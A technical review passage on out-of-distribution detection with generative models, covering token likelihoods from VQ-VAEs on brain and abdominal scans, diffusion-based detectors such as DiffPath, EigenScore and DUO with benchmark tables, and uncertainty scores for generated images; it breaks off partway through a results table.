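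Suppose each of the 400 tokens in a normal slice has a negative log-likelihood of 2 nats, and the total varies by about 60 nats from slice to slice. A lesion that covers four tokens at 9 nats each adds only 28 nats to the total, too little to stand out from that variation. If no normal token exceeds 7 nats, the thresholded score, which sums only the values above 7, is 36 nats for the slice with the lesion and 0 for a normal one.

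To locate the lesion, the method finds every token whose negative log-likelihood under the autoregressive network exceeds 5 nats, replaces it with one sampled from that network, and decodes the result. This gives a "restored" slice in which healthy tissue should replace the lesion. The method makes 15 such restorations and averages their differences from the original.

The method detected abnormal slices with an AUROC of 0.97 for brains and 0.83 for abdomens, compared with 0.90 and 0.65 for an ordinary VAE. These figures come from four brain and four abdominal volumes with artificial anomalies, and the researchers had used the same volumes to choose their thresholds. A public challenge with a secret test set provides better evidence. The method placed second there at detecting abnormal scans and third at locating the anomalies. It often missed anomalies about as bright as the tissue expected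 in their place, because the final map compares only brightness.

An autoregressive network also depends on the order in which it reads the tokens. Pinaya, Tudosiu and colleagues reduced this dependence in *Unsupervised brain imaging 3D anomaly detection and segmentation with transformers* by training transformers on several orders and averaging their log-likelihoods. During restoration, if the lesion comes early in the sequence, the network predicts all later tokens from the replacements, and the restored slice can drift from the original until the network replaces healthy tissue too.

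*MIM-OOD* (Naval Marimont, Siomos and Tarroni, 2023) avoids the fixed order by using two transformers that process the whole grid at once. The first learns to fill in masked tokens from the visible ones. The second learns to detect which tokens in a grid have been replaced with random ones. At test time, the second transformer picks out suspicious tokens and the first replaces them.

The training data were MRIs of 1,013 healthy young adults, and the test data were 200 images with brain tumours. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. The masked method scored 0.458 and an autoregressive transformer 0.301, both with the threshold that turned out best on the test images. The masked method took 9.5 seconds to process a batch of 32 images, and the autoregressive transformer took 244. An earlier ensemble of autoregressive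 transformers had scored 0.537, but with a different type of MRI and about 14 times as many training scans.

At the level of single tokens, the transformer trained to find artificially replaced tokens detected tumours with an AUROC of 0.859. This was slightly better than the masked model's probabilities, which scored 0.827, and better than the autoregressive model's, which scored 0.773.

### Results depend on the compression

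Pinaya, Graham and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI for Medical Imaging*, repeated the whole-scan test with their extension of MONAI, an open-source toolkit for medical imaging. They trained a VQ-VAE and a transformer on MRIs of brain tumours. The AUROC was 1.0 for each of eight collections of other scans. This confirms that the method works on a second kind of data. But some of the same researchers ran the original test, and the new one didn't include damaged brain scans, which are harder to detect.

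Graham and colleagues state in their 2022 study that no foreign scans received higher likelihoods than normal heads, but this holds only for their final model. They also trained versions with a simpler VQ-VAE, which used only squared error and had no discriminator. When this VQ-VAE halved each side of the scan four times, the AUROC was 1.00 for all ten foreign collections. With three halvings, each token covers 512 voxels instead of 4,096, so there are eight times as many tokens. The AUROC then fell to 0.00 on head MRIs, hippocampus MRIs, heads without skulls and heads dimmed to 1%, meaning that every one of these scans received a higher likelihood than every normal head.

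The training loss also affects detection. With four halvings, adding only the discriminator or only the perceptual loss reduced the AUROC on hippocampus MRIs to 0.01 or less, while adding both brought it back to 1.00. This pattern would have been hard to predict, and a user without examples of unfamiliar scans could not tell the good versions from the bad ones.

Graham, Pinaya and colleagues (2023) present the dependence on compression as a weakness of token likelihoods and offer an alternative in *Unsupervised 3D out-of-distribution detection with latent diffusion models*. They add noise to the VQ-GAN's features and remove it with a latent diffusion model. They then decode the result and compare it with the original scan, assuming that the model can restore only familiar scans well. The method needs a VQ-GAN that reconstructs scans well, but it doesn't need a likelihood. The table gives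 the AUROC of both methods for different numbers of halvings. With two halvings, a scan has more than 100,000 tokens, which is too many for the transformer.

| Scans | Transformer, 3 | Transformer, 4 | Diffusion, 2 | Diffusion, 3 | Diffusion, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver CT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Head MRI | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hippocampus MRI | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
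| Skull removed | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dimmed to 1% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mild noise (σ = 0.1) | 0.58 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strong noise (σ = 0.2) | 0.88 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Flipped left to right | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The diffusion model is clearly better with three halvings, and it detects noise that the transformer misses. But its results still depend on the choice of compression. With two halvings, it rates hippocampus MRIs and dimmed heads as more familiar than normal heads.

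With four halvings, the transformer's AUROC on strong noise also fell, from 0.98 in the 2022 study to 0.46 in the 2023 study, on damaged copies of the same 47 scans. The later version used a codebook of 1,024 entries instead of 256, shorter feature vectors and exact attention, and it isn't clear which of these caused the drop. The codebook size also varied with the number of halvings in 2023, so the simpler VQ-VAEs of 2022 give better evidence that compression matters.

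The group has given two explanations for the failure with three halvings. The journal version of the head-scan study suggests that a longer sequence is harder to learn. The diffusion study suggests that smaller patches make the tokens describe fine detail, which likelihood models are known to overweight. The second explanation seems more plausible, because the failure persisted when exact attention replaced approximate attention, so a poor approximation of long sequences can't be the whole cause. The transformer also assigned especially high probabilities to tokens in blank regions, such as missing slices. This looks like the tendency of Glow and PixelCNN to assign high likelihoods to plain images.

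### Probabilities of tokens and densities of pixels

A token sequence has a probability, while a flow gives an image a density. A change of coordinates can change which of two images has the higher density, but renumbering the codebook doesn't change any token's probability. This difference might seem to explain why token likelihoods can succeed where flows fail.

However, discrete outputs alone do not prevent the failure. PixelCNN has them and still gives house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs. The VAEs of Xiao and colleagues also have them, and the one trained on house numbers gave most single-colour images a higher likelihood than house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.213. Even a flow trained with dequantisation noise optimises a lower bound on a true probability. The transformer with three halvings also fails, although its tokens are as discrete as those of the successful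 version.

A test on small images better isolates the effect of the learned tokens. Graham and colleagues trained one transformer on the 784 pixels of FashionMNIST images and another on the 49 tokens that a VQ-VAE produced from the same images. The pixel transformer gave handwritten digits higher likelihoods than clothes, as other density models do, while the token transformer gave clothes the higher likelihoods. A pixel transformer normally treats each brightness level as a separate class, so both models presumably assign probabilities to discrete values, and the relevant difference is what those values describe.

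The sheet-and-thread example from Kamkari and colleagues helps explain why coarse tokens could be better. The thread has ten times the density of the sheet but produces only one sample in a thousand. If the space is divided into cubes with sides of 0.5, the total probability is 0.039 in the cube at the centre of the sheet and 0.0002 in the one at the centre of the thread, so the familiar sheet now ranks higher. With sides shorter than about 0.0025, the thread ranks higher again, because very small cubes reproduce the order of the densities. Quantisation therefore helps only if the cells are large enough for volume to affect the ranking.

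The comparison is loose because a VQ-GAN's cells are irregular regions, but it fits the results with different compression. With a codebook of 256 entries, a scan takes 12,584 bits to describe when each dimension is halved four times, and about 100,000 bits when each is halved three times. With fewer bits, each description covers more scans. Larger patches also make the tokens depend more on anatomy and less on texture, and the experiments don't separate these two effects.

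Large cells can remove differences between scans, and no second model can recover them from the tokens. If a familiar and an unfamiliar scan have the same tokens, their likelihoods are equal however good the transformer is. Mild noise on the head scans may be such a case. Its standard deviation is about 11.5 Hounsfield units, the scale of CT intensity, and it hardly changes the average token likelihood. The latent diffusion model, which compares its output with the original voxels, detects the same noise perfectly.

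One could add the reconstruction error back and use the full lower bound, but the two terms would then need weights that depend on how much pixel noise one assumes in the decoder. With little assumed noise, the reconstruction error dominates, and it performed poorly on its own.

The codebook, which is learned only from familiar images, also determines which differences between scans affect the likelihood. A change from one shade of tissue to another doesn't affect it if both shades share an entry, but can make the scan look rare if they have separate entries. Splitting an entry in two lowers the probability of every sequence that contained it, even though the scans haven't changed. Token likelihoods therefore don't depend on coordinates once the codebook is fixed, but they depend in a similar way on the choice of codebook.

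CIFAR-10 against house numbers would be a harder test of this approach than clothes against digits, but neither Graham and colleagues nor Naval Marimont and colleagues ran it on tokens. The later tokenizer papers have other aims. *SoftVQ-VAE* proposes an efficient tokenizer with continuous tokens, and *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for VQ-VAEs* studies generalisation. A useful test would vary the patch size and the codebook size separately and count the tokens that familiar and unfamiliar images share. It could then show whether the token model had learned what belongs in a photograph or was just no longer affected by the smooth surfaces that make house numbers so easy to predict.

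## Diffusion models as detectors

Researchers have tested diffusion models on small photographs and house numbers, a comparison still missing for token likelihoods. A trained diffusion model provides at least four kinds of OOD score: the image's likelihood, how well the model restores the image after noise is added, the path along which the image turns into noise, and how much the model's output changes when its input changes slightly. These scores can give opposite results for the same image.

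### Noise, denoising and the score function

Like the diffusion models described earlier, the ones used here learn from an image x with added Gaussian noise ε. Apart from a rescaling, the noisy image is

x_σ = x + σ · ε

where σ sets the noise level. Predicting ε is equivalent to predicting x, because either prediction determines the other. The formulas are simpler for a network that predicts x from x_σ and σ, called the denoiser, D.

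Usually many clean images could have produced the same noisy one. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each is. This is why a denoiser returns a blurry image when the noise is heavy.

If p_σ is the density of the noisy training images, the best denoiser satisfies Tweedie's formula:

D(x_σ) = x_σ + σ² ∇ log p_σ(x_σ)

The gradient ∇ log p_σ is called the score function, which is different from an OOD score. It points in the direction in which the log-density of noisy images rises fastest, so denoising moves an image towards more probable images.

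Suppose the data are single numbers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the added noise has standard deviation σ = 1. The noisy numbers have variance 2, so the score function is −x_σ/2 and the best prediction of the clean number is x_σ/2. A noisy value of 3 probably came from a smaller number plus positive noise, and the best guess for the clean number is 1.5.

A second formula, Miyasawa's identity, gives the remaining uncertainty about the clean image. The covariance of the clean images that could have produced x_σ equals σ² times the derivative of D at x_σ. In the example, the derivative is ½, so the clean value has a remaining variance of ½. For images, the derivative is a matrix, the Jacobian, which describes how each input value affects each output value. If small changes to x_σ cause large changes in the denoiser's output, the clean image is therefore highly uncertain.

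### Likelihood and the path to noise

A diffusion model can also turn an image into noise without any randomness. When σ rises by a small amount, the image moves by that amount times the predicted noise, (x_σ − D(x_σ))/σ. In the example, a number moves from x₀ to x₀√(1 + σ²), so all numbers spread apart by the same factor. The path is reversible, so the model acts as a continuous normalizing flow. Like Glow's, its log-likelihood has two terms, the Gaussian log-density at the end of the path and the logarithm of the total expansion along it. Kamkari and colleagues found that this log-likelihood fails on CIFAR-10 and house numbers in the same way as Glow's.

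Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, looked for the images to which diffusion models give the highest densities. An ordinary random sampler starts from a noisy image and draws one of the clean images that could have produced it, whereas they wanted the most probable one. Finding it exactly requires third derivatives of the log-density, so they used an approximation that is exact for Gaussian data. Like the random sampler, this approximation moves the image towards higher density, but it leaves out the noise that the sampler adds at every step.

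The search produced a blank image when it started from heavy noise, a cartoon-like drawing from moderate noise, and a blurry picture from light noise. The training data contained no cartoons. The images the search found had far higher likelihoods than any the ordinary sampler produced, and blurring an image also raised its likelihood. For a model of faces at 256 by 256 pixels, the likelihood had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image.

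Diffusion models almost never generate the cartoons that lie in their densest regions, which is direct evidence that those regions hold almost none of the models' probability.

DiffPath, which Heng and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the path to noise but not the density. It measures how fast the image moves along the path and how sharply the path bends. Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, use a similar score:

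s(x) = size of the summed predicted noise + size of its summed rate of change

Both sums use only five steps along the path. In the one-number example, the predicted noise at σ = 1 is 0.71 for x₀ = 1 and 2.12 for x₀ = 3, so the score grows with distance from the mean. A value close to 0 gets a score close to 0.

An unfamiliar image can score either higher or lower than familiar ones. In *EigenScore*, Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that, with CIFAR-10 as the training set, the predicted noise and its change were both smaller in size for images of house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images. To handle both cases, DiffPath fits a smooth density to the scores of familiar images and flags any image whose score is rare among them. The diffusion model doesn't have to be trained on the familiar images, because only this one-dimensional density describes what is familiar.

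### Why reconstruction error fails

Reconstruction methods, like the latent diffusion detector for head scans, assume that a model can restore only the kinds of image it has learned. DDPM-OOD, also from Graham and colleagues, compares reconstructions from several noise levels with the original, using squared error and LPIPS, a perceptual distance. LMD covers parts of the image and has the diffusion model fill them in.

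Li and colleagues found that the assumption failed for a diffusion transformer, a diffusion model whose denoiser is a transformer. They could not identify OOD images from its training loss.

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, explain how such failures arise by comparing two ideal denoisers. One, D_p, is the best possible denoiser for familiar images, and the other, D_q, is the best possible for the unfamiliar ones. Then

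error of D_p on OOD − error of D_p on ID = (error of D_q on OOD − error of D_p on ID) + average of ‖D_q − D_p‖² on OOD

where every error is an average squared error at the same noise level. The left side should be positive if reconstruction error is to work. The term in brackets is the denoisability gap, which compares how hard the two kinds of image are for a denoiser made for them. It is negative if the unfamiliar images are easier. The last term is the cost of using the wrong denoiser. By Tweedie's formula it is proportional to the squared difference between the two score functions, so Javid and colleagues call it the score mismatch. It is never negative.

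The ease of denoising some images can therefore outweigh the error added by using the wrong denoiser. But like the entropy identity for likelihoods, the equation holds for any pair of datasets and doesn't predict which term will be larger.

Javid and colleagues therefore estimated both terms with trained networks in place of the ideal denoisers. When the training set was CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and the OOD images were house numbers, the denoisability gap was negative, and the score mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of it, depending on the noise level. A detector that used simple reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.148 on house numbers after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.122 after training on CIFAR-100.

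An artificial example shows that unfamiliar data can score as more familiar than the familiar data, even if they vary as much in every direction but one. The familiar points lie on two parallel sheets, at heights −1 and +1. The unfamiliar points lie on a third sheet halfway between them, at height 0. Points are distributed the same way within each sheet, so only height distinguishes the familiar points from the unfamiliar ones.

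Given a noisy height y, the best denoiser for the familiar data predicts a height of tanh(y/σ²), and the remaining variance is 1 minus the square of this prediction. If σ = 1 and y = 0.5, it predicts 0.46. The point probably came from the upper sheet but could have come from the lower one, so the denoiser averages the two and predicts a height between them, where no familiar point lies. The table gives the average squared error in height and the average remaining variance at three noise levels.

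| σ | Error, ID | Error, OOD | Remaining variance, ID | Remaining variance, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

With light noise, the denoiser can identify the sheet a familiar point came from, but it wrongly moves unfamiliar points to one of those sheets. With heavier noise, it moves all points towards the middle, which is correct only for the unfamiliar ones. At σ = 1, a denoiser made for the middle sheet would always predict 0 and make no error, so the denoisability gap is −0.45. Adding the score mismatch of 0.39 gives a total of −0.06.

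The variance is always higher for unfamiliar points, as a detector needs, and Javid and colleagues prove that this holds at every noise level in the example. The denoiser is most uncertain about which sheet a noisy point came from when the point lies near the middle, and unfamiliar points lie there more often. At σ = 2, however, where reconstruction error fails most badly, the difference in variance is only 0.03, so the signal is very weak.

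The example also contradicts the claim in *EigenScore* that a single denoiser's average error is guaranteed to be larger on unfamiliar data. The proof compares two denoisers on the same data and shows that the one made for those data does better, but a detector compares one denoiser on two datasets, which the proof does not cover. For familiar data, the average error equals the average remaining variance, as the table shows, but for unfamiliar data the two can differ widely. Shoushtari is an author of both papers, so *DUO* in effect corrects the earlier *EigenScore*.

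### Measuring the sensitivity of the denoiser

EigenScore, the detector of Shoushtari and colleagues, uses the remaining variance as its OOD score. The covariance matrix for a small colour image has 3,072 rows and columns, but they need only its largest eigenvalues, which are the variances in the most uncertain directions. To find these, they shift the noisy image slightly in one direction, then in the opposite direction, and compare the denoiser's outputs. They use the difference as the next direction. After a few repetitions, the directions settle on those that change the output most. The score adds up the largest eigenvalues, usually three, at several noise levels, after standardising each level on familiar images.

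With the same noise levels, EigenScore averaged an AUROC of 0.834 over twelve pairs of datasets, compared with 0.652 for squared reconstruction error. EigenScore did slightly better with one eigenvalue (0.840) than with three.

Detection becomes weaker at high noise levels because the noise hides the image. The model's output then depends only on the overall distribution of the training images, which is the same for every input. The remaining covariance therefore approaches the covariance of the training data, as Javid and colleagues derive for mixtures of Gaussians. Shoushtari and colleagues instead attribute the weaker detection to all the eigenvalues approaching σ², but that limit is wrong. In the one-number example, the remaining variance is σ²/(1 + σ²), which approaches 1 as the noise grows.

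Sensitivity can also fail to detect out-of-distribution inputs. With σ = 1, the best denoiser for the one-number data is x_σ/2, whose derivative is ½ everywhere. An input of 100, which is 100 standard deviations from the mean, therefore has the same sensitivity as an input of 0. The average reconstruction error is (x² + 1)/4, which is 0.25 at 0 and about 2,500 at 100, so it detects this input easily.

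DUO therefore combines the two scores. Its reconstruction score is the squared error after a single denoising step, averaged over five noise levels. To measure sensitivity, DUO perturbs the noisy image in 32 random directions and records the response in an intermediate layer of the denoiser, whereas EigenScore searches for the best directions and uses the denoiser's output. DUO's sensitivity score is the sum of the three largest eigenvalues of the responses.

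Using an intermediate layer can help because later layers can cancel a response before it reaches the output. For the two sheets, Javid and colleagues constructed a nearly optimal denoiser whose output responds more to familiar points than to unfamiliar ones, although an earlier feature responds more to the unfamiliar ones. They also compared layers in trained networks, and on all four pairs of datasets they tested, the best intermediate layers separated familiar from unfamiliar images more clearly than the output did.

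To choose the layer without OOD images, they rotate familiar images by 90, 180 or 270 degrees or flip them upside down, and pick the layer whose sensitivity best detects the changed copies. They also use these copies to set the weight of each part of the final score. For CIFAR-10, the copies raised the sensitivity by 2.6 standard deviations and the reconstruction error by 0.4, so reconstruction got a weight of 21%. This is a reasonable way to choose settings, but rotated photographs are a limited substitute for other unfamiliar images, because they raised the reconstruction error while images of house numbers lower it.

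### The twelve-pair benchmark

Javid and colleagues compared DUO with twelve other detectors on four datasets of small colour images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN house numbers and CelebA faces. They paired each dataset, as the familiar one, with each of the other three, making twelve pairs. For each pair, they tested DUO on 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUROCs for six of the detectors.

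| Training set | OOD set | Likelihood | DDPM-OOD | LMD | DiffPath | EigenScore | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.507 | 0.922 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 0.671 | 0.928 | 0.848 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.753 | 0.992 | 0.950 | 0.964 | 0.888 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.558 | 0.618 | 0.601 | 0.554 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
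| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.545 | 0.944 | 0.821 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.599 | 0.642 | 0.834 | 0.885 | 0.873 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.480 | 0.462 | 0.569 | 0.475 | 0.642 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.484 | 0.496 | 0.595 | 0.887 | 0.427 | 0.544 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.481 | 0.870 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.661 | 0.839 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.635 | 0.963 | 0.780 | 0.919 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
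| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.660 | 0.972 | 0.749 | 0.941 | 0.982 | 0.994 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.636 | 0.996 | 0.872 | 0.328 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| **Average** | | 0.584 | 0.817 | 0.771 | 0.784 | 0.838 | 0.897 |

DUO has the best average, but its inventors ran the comparison, and some of the other methods did better elsewhere. Shoushtari and colleagues reported an average of 0.869 for EigenScore, with settings chosen on a validation set. That figure would cut DUO's lead from 0.059 to 0.028. EigenScore's results differ most on CIFAR-100 against CelebA, where it scored 0.700 in its own paper and 0.427 here. Its own paper also reports 0.448 on this pair with fixed settings, so the tuning probably explains most of the difference. The figures for likelihood, DDPM-OOD, LMD and DiffPath are identical in the two papers, so the second comparison is not an independent check on the first.

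The likelihood column is also a doubtful baseline. Kamkari and colleagues measured 0.064 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers and 0.996 for the reverse, while the benchmark's values are 0.545 and 0.635. Whatever the cause of the difference, the column's average of 0.584 is weak evidence about diffusion likelihoods in general.

The clearest gain from sensitivity is in detecting CIFAR-100 images with a model trained on CIFAR-10, where EigenScore and DUO both reach an AUROC of about 0.88 and the other four detectors stay below 0.62. When the model is trained on CIFAR-100 and must detect CIFAR-10 images, no detector exceeds 0.66. This may be because CIFAR-100 is more varied, so CIFAR-10 photographs stand out less from the training data. With 500 images from each dataset, an AUROC near 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.017, so DUO's advantage over EigenScore in this second test, 0.657 against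 0.642, could easily be chance.

With CIFAR-100 as the familiar images and CelebA faces as the unfamiliar ones, DUO scores 0.544, barely better than guessing, and DiffPath scores 0.887. But DiffPath used a single diffusion model for all twelve pairs, and that model was trained on CelebA, while DUO's was trained only on CIFAR-100. Training on the OOD set does not reliably help, though, since the same DiffPath model scored only 0.328 on faces when house numbers were the familiar images.

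DUO's settings contributed to its poor result on this pair. Sensitivity alone scored 0.501 and reconstruction alone 0.697, but reconstruction's weight, set using rotated copies, was only 32%. When Javid and colleagues chose the layer and noise levels using some CelebA images, the AUROC rose to 0.769. That version averaged 0.920 over all pairs. Comparing it with methods that use no OOD images would be unfair, but it shows that the layer and noise levels chosen using rotated copies were not the best available.

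Over all twelve pairs, sensitivity alone averaged 0.856 and simple reconstruction error averaged 0.704. DDPM-OOD, which is also a reconstruction method, averaged 0.817. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, simple reconstruction error scored 0.148 and DDPM-OOD scored 0.944, so two scores that are both called "reconstruction error" can rank the same images in opposite orders. DDPM-OOD compares image features and uses full reconstructions, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

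DDPM-OOD can have this problem too. When the training set was ImageNet photographs at 64 by 64 pixels, its AUROC on house numbers was 0.208, compared with 0.952 for DUO. On close-up textures, DUO scored 0.813 and an improved version of DiffPath scored 0.860. When the training set was larger photographs of human faces, DUO scored 0.999 on animal faces, while EigenScore scored only 0.532.

With CIFAR-10 as the training set, DiffPath detects TinyImageNet images with an AUROC of 0.993 but CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of only 0.554, although both datasets consist of photographs. TinyImageNet images are larger and must be shrunk to fit the model. Resizing had already changed results for an earlier detector by Heng and colleagues, so DiffPath may be detecting traces of resizing instead of unfamiliar content.

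The detectors also differ greatly in how much computation they need. The table gives the number of times each one runs the network per image, and the time this takes on an NVIDIA A100 processor.

| Detector | Network runs | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| LMD | 10,000 | 190.85 |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | 9.48 |
| DDPM-OOD | 350 | 3.62 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.29 |
| DUO | 197 | 0.28 |

DUO needs two runs for each of 32 directions at three noise levels, plus five runs for the reconstruction error. These runs are independent, so the processor can do them in parallel. DiffPath needs only ten runs but takes about as long as DUO, because its runs must be done one after another. LMD takes more than three minutes per image and still has a lower average than DDPM-OOD, so there is little reason to choose it on these data.

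Javid and colleagues also tried DUO on recorded movements of simulated robots, using diffusion models built for planning. DUO detected random movements almost perfectly. Its AUROCs for new medium-quality movements were only 0.51 to 0.58 when the familiar data were a mixture that already included such movements, as one would expect.

### Diffusion paths on medical images

A path-based detector does not need a new diffusion model for every kind of familiar image, which is useful in medicine, where many collections are small. Abdi and colleagues tested such a detector on six sets of medical images, including blood cells, skin lesions, tissue samples and chest X-rays. Their near-OOD images came from classes they had left out of the familiar data, and their far-OOD images came from the other collections. For sets with only two classes, the near-OOD task was to tell diseased from healthy, which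 is closer to diagnosis than to filtering out unsuitable scans.

One version of the path-based detector used a diffusion model trained on a single large medical collection, without retraining it for the task. Its average AUROC was 0.833 on near-OOD images and 0.937 on far-OOD images, compared with 0.758 and 0.774 for a diffusion-based reconstruction method and 0.563 and 0.354 for the likelihood of a Glow model. The detector was weaker on some sets, with an AUROC of 0.646 for left-out classes of TissueMNIST and 0.707 for images from other collections when COVID-19 images were in-distribution. It took 55 milliseconds per image, while the reconstruction method took 940.

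The choice of training images mattered more than one might expect, given the method's independence from them. The table gives the near-OOD AUROC on two of the sets. PathMNIST contains about 90,000 microscope images of tissue.

| The diffusion model trained on | Blood cells | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.597 | 0.456 |
| Blood cells | 0.886 | 0.738 |
| PathMNIST | 0.896 | 0.868 |
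| All colour sets together | 0.775 | – |
| All greyscale sets together | – | 0.597 |

A model trained on ordinary photographs performed close to chance. The model trained on tissue samples from PathMNIST did slightly better on blood cells than a model trained on them, probably because it had more images to learn from. When Abdi and colleagues trained on healthy blood cells alone, they needed about 10,000 images to approach the PathMNIST model's result.

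But combining all the colour sets made detection worse. The researchers suspect that a mixture of very different images flattens the bends in the paths that the score relies on, but they did not test this separately. To find a good training set, a hospital would have to try several on examples of the unfamiliar images it wants to detect. The method also gives one score for the whole image, so it doesn't show where the anomaly is.

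### Densities in feature space

Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the features of a ResNet-18 classifier instead of pixels. They tested the full likelihood and two other scores from this model.

One keeps only the log-density at the end of the path to noise and leaves out the expansion along the way. The other uses the classifier's five most probable classes. For each class, the diffusion model takes the class as an extra input and predicts the noise in a very noisy copy of the features. A softmax over the five errors gives the largest value to the class with the smallest error, and this value is the score. The table gives the near-OOD AUROCs of all three, with two points of comparison.

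| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full likelihood | 0.873 | 0.762 | 0.522 |
| End of the path only | 0.894 | 0.759 | 0.591 |
| Errors for five classes | 0.877 | 0.795 | 0.809 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.692 | 0.705 | 0.709 |
| Best of six established methods | 0.906 | 0.811 | 0.837 |

Leaving out the expansion term improved detection on two of the three datasets and made almost no difference on the third. The corresponding volume term in an ordinary Glow on pixels raised the likelihood of house numbers, so it seems to be the less useful part of the likelihood in feature space too. The end of the path also became useful much earlier in training. After 59 of 2,000 passes through the data, it separated familiar from unfamiliar images somewhat, while the full likelihood did not. Järve and colleagues attribute this to diffusion models' tendency to learn high noise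 levels first.

Only the score based on five classes still performed well on ImageNet-200. It is high when one class explains the features much better than the other four, which makes it similar to softmax confidence. The classifier also chooses the five classes. The score's good results are therefore evidence for the classifier as well as the diffusion model.

The classifier's features also seem to help when CIFAR-100 is the training set and CIFAR-10 is the OOD set, the pair on which every detector in the twelve-pair benchmark failed. The full likelihood in feature space had an AUROC of 0.731 on this pair, compared with 0.657 for DUO. However, the two experiments used different test images, and the ResNet-18 had learned from class labels, which DUO does not use. The labels may matter more than the density model. On CIFAR-10, the best near-OOD result in the table, 0.906, came from a method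 that only measures the distance from an image's features to those of nearby training images.

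## Uncertainty about generated images and video

A diffusion model may generate mostly good images but also a few with deformed or unrecognisable objects, which a user would like to discard without inspecting every image. Measuring how much several samples differ may not reveal these failures, because samples can also differ widely when the subject is varied. For example, a good model prompted for a dog should generate many different dogs.

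### Learned variety and doubt about the parameters

Suppose generated pictures of the sky vary only in brightness. One member of an ensemble draws brightness values with a mean of 84 and a standard deviation of 12, and another draws them with a mean of 116 and the same standard deviation. By the law of total variance, their pooled samples have a variance of 12² + 16² = 400. Two members that both have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 also give a pooled variance of 400.

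The networks in the second pair agree completely, so all of their spread is variety they have learned. In the first pair, 64% of the variance comes from disagreement about the mean, which more training data should reduce. The pooled spread doesn't distinguish the two cases. Samples from only one network in the first pair would be even less informative, because they would have a standard deviation of 12 and show no sign of the disagreement.

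Giving both networks the same random numbers removes the learned variety from the comparison. A generative model computes each image from random noise z, so we can write the first pair as 84 + 12z and 116 + 12z. For the same z, their outputs always differ by 32. If the networks were 100 + 12z and 100 + 20z instead, they would agree at z = 0 and differ by 16 at z = 2. Fixing z therefore gives a measure of disagreement for each sample, which a filter needs.

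Comparing networks' outputs for the same noise works only if the networks use the noise in the same way. The networks 100 + 20z and 100 − 20z produce the same distribution of outputs, yet their outputs differ by 80 at z = 2. Comparing slightly altered copies of one network is therefore safer than comparing networks from unrelated training runs.

Researchers first used ensembles to estimate this uncertainty. In 2024, Berry and colleagues trained an efficient ensemble of diffusion models and measured the mutual information between the output and the choice of ensemble member. Their method, DECU, gives one value for each class or other input, so it can't identify individual bad images. Chan and colleagues trained an extra network that produces many sets of weights for a diffusion model, for tasks such as sharpening a low-resolution image.

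BayesDiff, which Kou and colleagues published the same year, works on an already trained model. It applies a Laplace approximation to the last layer, draws new weights at every denoising step and carries a variance for each pixel through to the final image.

### Comparing what the images show

Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, use the same last-layer approximation but leave the sampling procedure alone. They generate an image from noise z with the original weights, then draw five new sets of last-layer weights and generate five more images from the same z. Each set of weights stays fixed for a whole image. CLIP, the network trained on images and captions, turns the images into feature vectors, and the uncertainty is the entropy of a Gaussian fitted to them:

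u(z) = ½ Σ log[2πe (v_k + σ²)]

where v_k is the variance of feature k over the images and σ is fixed at 0.001. If all the versions show the same black swan, the features hardly vary and u is low. If one shows a swan and another an unidentifiable dark shape, u is high.

The last layer contains only a small fraction of these networks' parameters. It has about 14,000 of the 421 million in ADM, a convolutional diffusion model with attention layers, and 18,000 of the 500 million in UViT, a diffusion transformer.

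To test the score, Jazbec and colleagues generated 12,000 ImageNet-style pictures with each model and kept the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty. They measured the quality of the remaining set by its Fréchet inception distance (FID), precision and recall. FID is the distance between a Gaussian fitted to the features of generated images and another fitted to those of real images. Precision is the share of generated images that fall in the region of feature space covered by real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall in the region covered by generated ones. A lower FID and higher precision and recall indicate a better set.

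The baselines include BayesDiff, which measures how sensitive the denoiser is to random perturbations. They also include realism and rarity, two scores that don't estimate uncertainty but compare each generated image with real images in feature space. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Kept images | ADM: FID | Precision | Recall | UViT: FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
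| Random choice | 11.31 | 58.9% | 70.7% | 9.46 | 60.9% | 73.8% |
| Highest likelihood | 11.86 | 58.2% | 70.5% | – | – | – |
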